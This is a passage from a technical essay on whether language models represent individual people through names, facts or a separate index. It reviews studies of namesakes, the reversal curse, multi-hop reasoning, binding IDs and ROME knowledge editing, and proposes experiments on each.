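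The surrounding text also affected which famous person's name the model predicted. The most likely word after "Marco" was "Rubio" (98 percent) in the news prompt, but "Polo" (68 percent) in the prompt beginning "A newly published biography of". After "Benjamin", it was "Netanyahu" in the news prompt and "Franklin" in the biography prompt.

A name-string account can easily explain these predictions, because they may only reflect which surnames follow which first names in certain kinds of text. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Shwartz and colleagues had each model complete "Donald is a" fifty times, and did the same with other first names. They then removed the names and trained classifiers to identify which of two names had been used from the remaining text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score for the largest GPT-2 was 0.55, but "Donald" scored 0.92 and "Bernie"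 0.97. The model was apparently writing about the famous politicians, or at least using vocabulary associated with them, even though the prompt didn't indicate any particular person.

The effect can occur in texts about strangers. The researchers gave question-answering models short passages about two people and swapped the people's names to see whether the answers changed. In one version of RoBERTa, a model that processes text but doesn't normally generate it, about 10 percent of swaps changed the answer, compared with 35 percent for the name "Hillary". The effect almost disappeared in versions trained on a different task, in which names mostly don't refer to anyone in particular, so it doesn't seem to be inherent in how such models handle names.

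On the fact-bundle account, "Donald" would activate facts about Trump by default, and the surrounding text would have to override them. The name would activate Trump's index on the person-index account. On both accounts, a model would have more trouble representing an obscure man called Michael Jordan, because it may already be representing the basketball player by the end of the name.

This pull seems weak when the prompt supplies information about several bearers. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* examined biographies that described only one person although the passages in the prompt covered several. Each model chose the namesake with the most Wikipedia page views in only 45 to 55 percent of these cases. The passages covered 2.2 namesakes on average, so choosing at random would have given roughly 45 percent or a little less.

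### Better collisions

None of these studies has namesakes whom the text distinguishes without describing. A small change in word order could do this. Suppose a passage about a woman called Anna Weber continues in one of two ways:

- Another letter from Anna Weber arrived.
- A letter from another Anna Weber arrived.

Only the second sentence introduces a new woman, and it adds almost nothing about her. Both versions then continue with the same words, which mention Anna Weber again. If the model has an index for each woman, its state at that mention should be further from its state for the original Anna Weber in the second version than in the first. The distance should be almost the same in both versions if the model has only the name and the facts. But these women exist only in the prompt, so experimenters would have to put similar cues into a model's training documents to find out what it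 stores about namesakes.

Researchers could also use real namesakes with very similar lives. The elder and younger Johann Strauss were both Viennese composers and conductors famous for their waltzes, whereas the basketball player Michael Jordan has little in common with a mycologist of the same name. If a state is a sum of name, facts and index with squared lengths N, F and P, then two mentions of one person have a similarity of 1, and two mentions of namesakes fall short of this by

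gap = (F · (1 − s) + P) / (N + F + P)

where s is the share of facts the namesakes have in common. The table compares a model with equal parts of name and facts with one that also has an equally large index.

| Share of facts in common (s) | Gap without an index | Gap with an index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Researchers could measure this gap for many pairs of namesakes, using sentences that cover the same topics for both people so that the gap doesn't partly reflect differences between the sentences. They could then plot the gap against the share of listed facts that match and extend the line to the point where all the facts match. Any gap remaining at that point would have to come from something besides the listed facts. A small one would not be convincing evidence that the model represents the two people as individuals, because it could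 come from an unlisted fact.

The twin-brother test for the two Anna Webers would also work with real namesakes, such as the elder and younger Johann Strauss. An experimenter could train a model on documents in which the composer of the *Radetzky March*, the elder Strauss, has a sister called Ruth. The experimenter would then ask whether the Johann Strauss who died in 1849 (the elder) has a sister, and whether the one who died in 1899 (the younger) does. The questions use years of death because, if they mentioned the march, the model could simply associate Ruth with it.

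As before, the new fact should spread between any two people with the same name if the name-string account is right, and between none if the person-index account is right. If the fact-bundle account is right, the model would probably say that the younger Strauss also has a sister called Ruth, because he shares so many facts with his father, but it would not apply a new fact about the mycologist to the basketball player. The experimenter would also have to ask about people with unrelated names, in case training had made the model likely to say that everyone has a sister called Ruth.

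It would be worth teaching the model new facts about both the mycologist and the basketball player. If the model strongly favors the famous bearer of a name, it could attach a fact about the mycologist to the basketball player more often than the reverse. An experimenter could use knowledge editing instead of ordinary training, but an edit that acts on the name alone might affect everyone with that name, whatever the model had stored about them before.

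## One person under several names and descriptions

Aliases and definite descriptions give one person several labels, which is the reverse of the namesake problem. If a model has one element for Samuel Clemens, then "Samuel Clemens", "Mark Twain" and "the author of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*" should all lead to it. A fact the model learns under one label should also be available under the others.

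There is some evidence that models link a person's aliases. The search for entity cells found the same neuron for most spellings of "Barack Obama", and Sakata and colleagues could group many mentions of an entity even when the names differed. But a person's aliases usually come with the same facts, so neither result shows whether the model uses an index or a bundle of facts. A definite description is a harder test because it may share no words with the name and supplies only one fact. The model has to get from that fact to the person, or at least to the other facts about them.

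### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model that learns a description of someone can name the person when given the description. They invented people such as Daphne Barrington, the director of the film *A Journey Through Time*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 and smaller Llama models on many rewordings of each fact. The name always came first for some people, and the description always came first for others. A third group appeared in both orders, which gave the models a chance to learn that facts of this kind can be stated either way.

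The results for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 were stark.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, when given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

The second experiment used real people. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it got 79 percent right, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then named each parent and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded only 33 percent of the time, although it had already named the parent in every pair when given the child. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

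This comparison is less controlled than the first. The children are famous and most of the parents are not, so GPT-4's training data presumably contained far more text that named the child before the parent than the reverse. A chat model may also decline to answer questions about private individuals, but the researchers found a similar gap in Llama models without chat training, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

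The models can usually answer the reversed question when the prompt contains the statement about Barrington, so they can make the inference. They have difficulty recalling the fact from their weights.

### Causes and remedies

The way an MLP neuron works may explain why order matters. Suppose that training on the Barrington sentences produces a neuron whose pattern k matches her name and whose output v makes the title of her film more likely. When a question mentions only the film, the incoming vector doesn't match k, so the neuron stays near zero. Answering that question would take a neuron with the film in its pattern and her name in its output, and training on those sentences gives the model no reason to form one. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, derived much the same result for simplified models,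 in which strengthening the weights from A to B need not strengthen those from B to A.

The most direct remedy is to train models on the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their usual word order. The models became much better at answering reversed questions. But this method teaches the two directions separately, so it would work whether or not the model had a shared element for the person.

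In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on biographies that put the name first could choose the right name for a description from a list, but could not produce it without the list. Given the name, a model can recall the facts attached to it and compare them with the description. Models trained on biographies that put the description first could not do this. The models seem to have a strong tendency to recall facts by name rather than by description.

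Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that the reversal curse arises because a transformer represents a concept in one way when it reads it as the subject of a sentence and in another when it predicts it as the answer. What the model learns about the first representation may then not carry over to the second. They also built a model that learned to predict internal representations rather than words, and it could reverse facts without special training data. If they are right about ordinary transformers, a model's person index may have two elements for Daphne Barrington, one for reading her name and one for writing it.

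### Why a failed retrieval doesn't rule out an index

Suppose instead that the model does have a single index p for Barrington. The two questions would use it as follows:

"Who is Daphne Barrington?": name → p → description

"Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?": description → p → name

The name-first sentences train the model only on the two steps in the first line. The model could have a working index and still fail to reach it from the film, or reach it and fail to write out the name. So the reversal curse is evidence only against an index whose links work in both directions, as the lines on Strawson's map presumably do. An index with one-way links would produce the same scores.

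People have a milder version of this problem. Someone may fail to recall an actor's name from a description of a film but recognise it immediately when they hear it, and we wouldn't normally conclude that they have no concept of the actor as an individual.

The reversal test also measures only whether the model can find a name. To test for a shared element, an experimenter would first train the model until it could get from the name to the description and back. The experimenter would then teach it a new fact under the description alone, such as "The director of *A Journey Through Time* has a twin brother", and ask whether Daphne Barrington has a twin. If the model said no, that would count against a shared element, because the model could already connect the name and the description in both directions. A yes would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recalled the name internally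 while training on the description and attached the new fact to the name.

### The unnamed person in a two-step question

Researchers can check whether a description makes a model recall a name by having it complete a sentence about someone who is described but not named. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", that person is Stevie Wonder. A model could in principle have memorised the answer as a single fact, but otherwise it has to work out who the singer is and then recall his mother.

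Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied about 45,000 such prompts in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They applied the model's final step to its state at the end of the description to get a score for the first token of the singer's name. This score was often higher than when the description picked out someone else, for instance by mentioning a different song, and this happened more often in larger models. The evidence that the models then used the singer to find his mother was weaker and did not clearly improve with size. It also varied widely with the type of question, and for some types the models seemed to use both steps in more than 80 percent of prompts.

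In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied where the second step fails. They found that, given a prompt like "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", models typically identify John Lennon in the early layers, at the end of the description, and look up his spouse in later layers, at the end of the prompt. If a model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that would have added facts about him have already run.

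To test this, the researchers copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, so that the state passed through the intervening layers a second time. For up to 66 percent of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. The figure is generous because the researchers could try many pairs of layers for each question. Still, it suggests that many wrong answers arose because the state formed too late for the lookup, and that the state a description produces can go through the same lookup as the state a name produces. A shared element would explain this well, but so would a model that turns the description into the name "John Lennon" and then treats it like any other name.

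*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) directly compares models' states after a description with their states for a name, using objects rather than people. Three small models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters, received descriptions of 200 everyday things, each followed by "This object is called". The study compared each model's state at the word "called" with its state for the right name and for ten other names of similar familiarity and length. The right name tended to rank higher than chance or word overlap would predict, with every model and every type of description.

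The causal evidence was more mixed. Copying the states at all the description's tokens into an empty prompt made the right name more likely, but this comes close to copying the description itself. Copying only the state at "called" had little effect in the models' middle layers. That state should have been enough if the models had formed a compact representation of the object by those layers, unless the representation was at another position. In addition, object nouns name kinds of things, so a model can produce the word "hammock" without representing a particular hammock.

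### A lens made of words

The most detailed evidence comes from much larger commercial models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

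J = average of (change in final state / change in current state)

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final states into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A state that lies far along the "spider" direction tends to make the model write "spider" at some point, though not necessarily next.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the state's component along "spider" with one of equal size along "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps redirected the answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

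The "ant" direction might simply contain some of the answer, "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the unnamed animal to compute the answer.

In one of their examples, the researchers asked the model for the nationality of the man who wrote the music for *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, without naming him. The model normally answers "Russian". "Tchaikovsky" is several tokens long, so it has no direction of its own in the basic lens. The researchers therefore had Claude write varied passages that would naturally continue with his name but stopped just before it. They averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages, then centred and rescaled the averages to bring out what distinguishes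 one word's passages from another's. Replacing the resulting Tchaikovsky direction with a Beethoven one changed the answer to "German", and the opposite exchange worked on a question about Beethoven.

So a description of a person can put something into the model's state that leads to further facts about him, but the method doesn't show that this is an index. Passages that lead up to "Beethoven" are likely to mention German and Viennese things, so the direction may include his nationality. The researchers also don't report the same timing check for this example.

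More generally, every direction in the lens belongs to a word, so the lens can detect a name but not which person it refers to. A high score for "Stevie" could reflect Stevie Wonder or Stevie Nicks. The composers of the *Radetzky March* and *The Blue Danube*, who are father and son, would both come out as "Strauss". Gurnee and colleagues themselves note that the lens yields a list of concepts without showing how the model connects them.

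The broad effects of some exchanges are ambiguous in the same way. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Such exchanges gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries. The person-index account predicts a single element that gives access to many facts. But typing "China" into the question would have the same effect, so the lens may have found only the model's internal version of the word.

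Another result makes this reading more plausible. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers averaged the model's states over prompts that implied the same intermediate answer through different clues. They then split each average into a part made of at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation.

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers redirected |
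|---|---|
| The part made of word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word directions held at their original values | 6% |

If the model had an index that worked independently of words, the index should be in the remainder, and exchanging the remainder while holding the words fixed should redirect the answer. The exchange rarely redirected it, which is some evidence against such an index. However, the word directions can include related facts as well as the name, and an index could partly overlap with them.

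The two Johann Strausses, father and son, would make a better test. An experimenter could write a prompt about a piece by each man, asking when its composer died, and then exchange only the remainders between the two prompts. If the lens showed "Strauss" in both prompts and the exchange swapped the answers, 1849 and 1899, then something other than the name would distinguish the father from the son. That something could still be a bundle of facts, since each prompt mentions a different piece.

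### Superman and Clark Kent

A model that treated all of a person's names as interchangeable would instead make mistakes about what people believe. If Superman lifted a car, then Clark Kent lifted a car. But Lois Lane can believe that Superman lifted a car without believing that Clark Kent did, because she doesn't know that they are the same man. This is a version of Frege's puzzle about the evening star and the morning star, which are both Venus.

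Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, give a short proof that fixed meanings can't account for this. Suppose that the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts, that each part means the same in every sentence, and that the two names have the same meaning. Then

meaning("Lois believes Superman is a hero") = f(Lois believes, Superman, is a hero)

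= f(Lois believes, Clark Kent, is a hero) = meaning("Lois believes Clark Kent is a hero")

But one sentence can be true while the other is false, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. A model therefore needs to represent both that the person is the same and that the names differ. In the three-part sum h = n + f + p, the index p could represent the first and the spelling n the second. A model with only the index would attribute Lois's beliefs about Superman to her beliefs about Clark Kent as well, and a model with only the spellings could not infer that Clark Kent lifted the car from the fact that Superman did.

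The researchers tested this on two older models, GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and BERT-large (340 million). They used Superman only as an illustration. Their test sentences paired a name with a definite description, such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". One of these can be true and the other false, because she might want to meet Gagarin without knowing what he did. Other pairs, such as "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos", have to be true or false together. Not all the items were people. The researchers kept only items for which the model could already complete the link between name and description.

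The researchers trained a probe to judge from the model's states whether two sentences were equivalent. It was right every time, but it only had to detect whether the verb was one like "wants" or one like "speaks". So the researchers joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the expression in only one clause. Every sentence now contained both kinds of verb, and accuracy fell to about chance, at 50.4 percent for GPT-2 and 51.0 percent for BERT.

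| | Equivalent pairs judged correctly | Non-equivalent pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 85.3% | 15.5% |
| BERT-large | 72.4% | 29.6% |

The probes labelled most pairs "equivalent", whether or not they were, so the high figures in the first column don't show that the models recognised the same person in both sentences. Wu and colleagues also compared the models' states for the sentences without a probe, and found no reliable sign that equivalent pairs were more similar.

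The negative result covers only what a simple probe could extract from one vector per sentence. A model might keep the relevant information at the name or the verb without combining it in that vector. The researchers also found that further training on meaning might teach models the distinction. Current models are much more capable, but the Superman example would be a poor test for them because philosophers have been explaining it in print for decades.

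An invented person would be better. A story could say that the baker Tom Hale writes thrillers as "R. J. Voss", and that his sister knows this but his landlord doesn't. If the landlord admires Voss, he admires Hale in the sense that Hale wrote the books he admires. It doesn't follow that the landlord would say he admires Tom Hale, though the sister would say that he does. To answer questions about this, a model would have to distinguish the man from his two names, and what the sister knows from what the landlord knows. Researchers could then look for a component that the two names share when the text reports what Hale did, and check whether the names still have separate effects when it reports what the landlord thinks.

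### Recognising a character again

In an early attempt to test for individuals directly, Bruera and Herbelot matched the characters in one half of a novel with those in the other. For each character in the first half, they ranked all the characters in the second half by how similar their vectors were to that character's, and they did the same with the novel's most frequent common nouns. The right noun most often came first, while the right character was more often further down the ranking.

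Changes in a character's circumstances between the two halves don't seem to explain this. The researchers also shuffled each novel's sentences before splitting them, which spread every stage of a character's life over both halves, and the results were no different. But every model confused characters more when a novel contained more of them. We would expect this if the vectors mainly recorded the kind of thing each person does, since the characters in a novel talk, travel and dine with one another, and are described in much the same words.

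The models' vectors were also unlikely to reveal an index. For BERT and ELMo, another model of that period, each vector was an average of the model's states at the gaps where names had been hidden. Such a state mostly reflects what sort of word would fit the gap, and almost any character's name would fit in "___ bowed and left the room". The models also processed one sentence at a time, so they couldn't use an earlier scene to identify who had bowed.

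In a second version of the test, the models had to match characters between the novel and its Wikipedia page instead of between two halves of the novel. BERT and ELMo did about as well as before and were again worse with characters than with common nouns. They evidently captured something about the characters that was present in both texts despite the difference in style, though it could have been the characters' roles in the plot.

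The experiment did not test aliases, because each character had a single label throughout. A version for current models could require the model to connect each character's names. The model could process the whole novel in order, with each character taking a new name at the midpoint and a single sentence linking the new name to the old. Matching the characters before and after the change would then depend on whether the model had used that sentence, especially for minor characters who do much the same things as everyone else.

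## Different people with the same description in one text

A model may have learned about the characters in a published novel during training, which is a drawback for such a test. People invented in a prompt avoid this problem. The model has no stored facts about an Alice who first appears in the prompt, so if it keeps her apart from Bob, it must have built whatever separates them while processing the prompt. The experimenter also chooses every fact about Alice and Bob and can make them as alike as the test requires, which is impossible with real people such as the elder and younger Johann Strauss.

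A model has some associations with the names, as GPT-2 did with "Donald", but it can't infer which city this Alice is in from what it has learned about people called Alice.

### Matching tags

Paperno uses the example "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo". To answer a question about Bob, a model needs more than a record of the two people and two cities, because "Alice is in Tokyo, Bob is in Paris" contains the same ones. It has to link each person to the right city, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model marks the two members of each pair with matching tags, or binding IDs. The states at the four words would then be

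Alice: f(Alice) + b₁, Paris: g(Paris) + c₁

Bob: f(Bob) + b₂, Tokyo: g(Tokyo) + c₂

Here f and g depend only on the word, while b and c depend only on which pair the word belongs to. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the city whose tag matches Bob's.

In their own prompts, Feng and Steinhardt described people as living in "the capital city of France" or "the capital city of Thailand", and their main model was a LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. They averaged the state at each country over 500 samples and subtracted the first country's average from the second's. This cancels out the particular countries and leaves an estimate of the difference between the tags, c₂ − c₁. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags and leave the countries where they are. In Paperno's example, the model should now place Alice in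 Tokyo.

| Tags exchanged | Original answer, first person | Original answer, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the people | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

The measure compares only the two countries in the text, so a confused model would have kept the original answer about half the time. Scores near zero mean the model consistently switched to the other country. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original answers, which would be surprising if the intervention had only damaged the model. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

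The tag is also separate from the word's position as later layers compute it. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people gradually swapped places, the answers hardly changed.

But the tag doesn't seem to be specific to the person. In texts with three pairs, the researchers replaced the tags with ones estimated from other kinds of text. Accuracy was 80 percent with tags from a task about fruit, 71 percent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 47 percent with tags from short biographies, compared with 88 percent with tags from the same task and 33 percent by chance. So the vector that marks the second person in one text is similar enough to the vector that marks the second shape in another for the model to use either.

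Paperno likens binding IDs to the file cards in the linguist Irene Heim's theory. In that theory, a listener starts a new numbered card for each thing a text introduces and adds to the card when the text mentions that thing again. The comparison is attractive, but Feng and Steinhardt's prompts don't show that a binding ID stays with a person through a story, because they introduce each person once and then end with a question.

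### Three routes to the answer

Two or three pairs are also too few to show how a model handles many people. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 clauses and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer.

The positional mechanism identifies which clause the question concerns by its place in the order, such as second, and takes the answer from there. The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question to find the clause that contains it. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer word. A model needs something like this pointer to answer "Who loves tea?" after "Tim loves tea", because attention only carries information forwards through a text, so the state at "Tim" can't include "tea". Instead, the state at "tea" receives a pointer to "Tim", which the model retrieves when "tea" appears in the question.

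The researchers separated the three with pairs of prompts. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the state at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

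| What the copied state contributes | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| "Second clause" (positional) | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| None of these | tea |

In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the positional mechanism determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of a 20-clause list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20 percent of answers, and many of the rest came from clauses near the correct one. The model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms there. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the last item in a clause, and the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same broad pattern.

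Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the mixture in a formula, which gives clause i the score

score(i) = w · bell(i − i_P) + u · [i = i_L] + v · [i = i_R]

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the three mechanisms point to, and the bell curve is wider in the middle of the list. The weights u and v also depend on where in the list their clauses are. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for the small Gemma model scored 0.95 on average. Exact position alone scored 0.44, less than assigning every clause the same probability. The contrast overstates the importance of the two extra mechanisms, though. Blurred position without either of them scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for.

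The reflexive pointer leads directly to one thing, as an index would, but it must identify that thing by its word. In the example above, the pointer to "pie" comes from the second clause of one prompt and leads to "pie" in the third clause of another. To check that the copied state held a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which appeared nowhere in the first. Copying the state then failed to produce "cod", although copying it one layer later did.

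### The current person and the previous one

*Slot Machines* looks at how a model represents several characters at a single token. The researchers wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, with four sentences per character that imply one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They trained a probe to identify, at the end of every sentence, the traits of all the characters so far. The main model was Qwen3-32B, which is larger than most models in research on names.

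The probe could use one or more "slots", each a different way of reading the same 15 traits. It was right 29.7 percent of the time with one slot, 47.0 percent with two, and 56.3 percent with four. One slot specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the character just before. The probe could almost always read the current character's trait and could usually read the previous one's. Accuracy fell for earlier characters, except for the very first. The two slots' weights were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), so "the current character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" lie along different directions.

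This fits poorly with the person-index account. When the text moves from George to Mark, the model represents George's patience along a different direction at the new tokens and uses the old direction for Mark's trait. The slots represent roles that characters fill in turn. They behaved similarly in conversations where a user and an assistant took turns describing characters, following the order of turns rather than belonging to either speaker.

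The model also makes limited use of the second slot, which holds the previous character. In patching experiments with shorter lists, the name it gave for "the tall character" depended on the states at that character's own words. Changing the states at the next character's words had almost no effect, even though those states also contain the trait. The same kind of change did affect the answer to "Who came after Alice?", so the model seems to use the second slot to relate neighbours, not to look up a character by trait.

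A harder example is "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", where the word "food" is linked to both people. Qwen3-32B was barely above chance at completing statements about who prepared or consumed what. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded, so the leading models may have ways of distinguishing people that nobody has found in open models.

### Two pills

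Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a different word for every person and object in a prompt, so their results don't show what happens when two people share a name. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, which uses objects in boxes. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, then says that some objects are put in, removed or moved, and ends with a question about what one box contains.

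CodeLlama-13B apparently gathers the information needed to answer a question only when the question arrives, rather than updating a record of all the boxes as it reads. A probe at the last token located fewer than 30 percent of the mentioned objects correctly, where chance would be about 12 percent. A probe for whether an object was in the queried box was right nearly 90 percent of the time, where chance was about 50 percent.

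When an object leaves a box, the model marks the object's word with a kind of "removed" tag, which later makes that word less likely as an answer for any box. This causes no errors when there is only one object of each kind, but Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail when two boxes hold the same kind of object. One of their prompts puts a pill in Box 0 and a jar and a pill in Box 3, then removes "the pill" from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in 56 percent of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27 percent. Erasing the tag at the word "pill" in the removal instruction, at the most effective layer, restored the pill to the model's answer for Box 3 in about three quarters of these failures.

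The wording may have contributed to the errors, because "the pill" suggests that there is only one. Still, the intervention shows that the tag caused many of them. The model had attached a change in one object to a word that two objects shared, as the name-string account predicts for namesakes.

### Two men called John

A prompt about people could begin like this:

"John is a tall baker from Leeds. Another man called John is also a tall baker from Leeds."

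The text describes the two men identically, so a model can represent them separately only by using the word "another" and the order in which they appear.

| Mechanism | Could it keep the two Johns apart? |
|---|---|
| Binding ID | Yes, if the second John gets a new tag |
| Positional | Yes, by the order of the clauses |
| Lexical | No, because "John" matches both |
| Reflexive | No, if the pointer identifies its target by the word |
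| Current and previous slots | For a while, but their roles change as the text continues |

Any question about the listed facts has the same answer for both men, so the text has to include another fact about only one of them for the model's answers to reveal a difference. The simplest addition is "The second John left the bakery", followed by a question about who is still there. If models mark people who leave the same way they mark removed objects, some models should answer that no John remains.

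The formula from *Mixing Mechanisms* suggests another test. Suppose two of 20 clauses are about men called John, who like different drinks, and the question is what the second John likes. The lexical term would favor both clauses, so the model would have to use position to tell them apart. It should therefore do well if the Johns are in clauses 1 and 20, but often confuse them if they are in clauses 10 and 11, where the bell curve is wide. This assumes that the formula applies to repeated names and that the model can tell which clause "the second John" refers to.

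Neither test would show whether the model has an index for each man or only an address for each place in the text. For that, the men have to move around the text while remaining the same men. The story could continue:

"The second John sat by the window. The John by the window lent the other a pen. The man who borrowed the pen has a twin brother."

The first John has the twin, although the last sentence contains neither his name nor his number. An experimenter could swap the tags where the two men are introduced, rerun the model on the rest of the story, and see whether it now assigns the twin to the second John. If it did, and if the same tag reappeared at "the man who borrowed the pen", the model would have tracked one man through several descriptions. Being the first man introduced is also a fact about him, but as with the relabelled Anna Webers, a fact used this way would serve as an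 index within the story.

A tag that the model assigned by order of appearance could still represent an individual if it stayed with the same person throughout the text, even when that person's position changed. But the existing experiments mostly show that the tags follow order of appearance. The best evidence for something more is that Feng and Steinhardt could shift the positions without disturbing the links.

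*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026), the study of coloured shapes that Paperno describes in his talk, also separates properties that ordinary text mixes together. The researchers steered the direction for an object's position independently of the direction for its role in the question, which is either the object being located or the point of comparison. Steering position also worked when the models received the scene as a written description instead of a picture. It flipped up to 54 percent of answers in the least affected model and up to 87 percent in the most affected. Strengthening the role direction made answers more consistent when the question swapped the two objects, in all nine combinations of model and input.

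These are objects in scenes, though, not named people. The method also could not have found an index for a particular object, because Song and colleagues isolated position by averaging over all the objects in the same place, which would have removed any marker specific to one circle.

### Barack Obama in many texts

Even if binding IDs tracked each John perfectly, they would last only as long as the text, because they exist in activations that the model computes afresh for every prompt. The weights store the method for assigning and matching the IDs, but not which ID a particular John had in an earlier text.

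Barack Obama might be the first person in one document, the fifth in another and the only one in a third. If his state in each is the three-part sum plus a tag for that text,

h = n + f + p + b_k

then the name n, the facts f and any lasting index p can stay the same from document to document, but k varies. Training on thousands of documents about Obama could link his facts to the part of the state that recurs. It could not link them to b₂, because b₂ will mark somebody else in the next document, or a blue square. The binding ID therefore can't be the lasting index p, however well it works within a text.

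The results still have some bearing on whether p exists, because they show that a transformer can learn to represent what distinguishes two things separately from what it represents about them. A person index would therefore be consistent with how these models work. But the pressure to learn one is weaker, because a model can answer most questions about Obama from his name and facts alone, whereas a text with several people in it is hard to continue without tags of some kind. A model that confused the two Johns might still have a stored index for Obama, since it would have had thousands of documents from which to learn that index and only two sentences in which to tell the Johns apart.

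## Editing a person's facts

If a model has a stored index for Barack Obama, the index should stay the same when a fact about him changes. Knowledge editing can test this. A researcher changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a subject, for example that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Unlike a statement in a prompt, the edit affects every text the model processes afterwards. The researcher can then ask about the same person under another name, about other people with that name, and about facts that the edit didn't target.

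### How ROME makes an edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one of the best-known methods, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact, using a procedure they call causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which made the right answer ("Seattle") less likely. They then restored internal states to their values from the run without noise. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

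ROME therefore edits a single MLP block in the middle layers. There, a matrix W turns the list of neuron activations into the block's output. Meng and colleagues call the list of activations a key and the output a value, so W works like a table that gives a value for each key. To change Curie's profession to doctor in the model, ROME changes the value for his name in three steps.

ROME first finds the key, k\*. It runs the model on 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, each followed by "Pierre Curie", records the key at the last token of the name, and averages the 50 results.

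Second, it searches for a value v\*, a vector that makes the model answer "medicine" when v\* replaces the block's output at the name. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Pierre Curie is a". Meng and colleagues added this penalty to limit what they call "essence drift", so that the model keeps treating the subject as the same kind of thing.

Third, it changes the matrix so that k\* gives v\*, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible:

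new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

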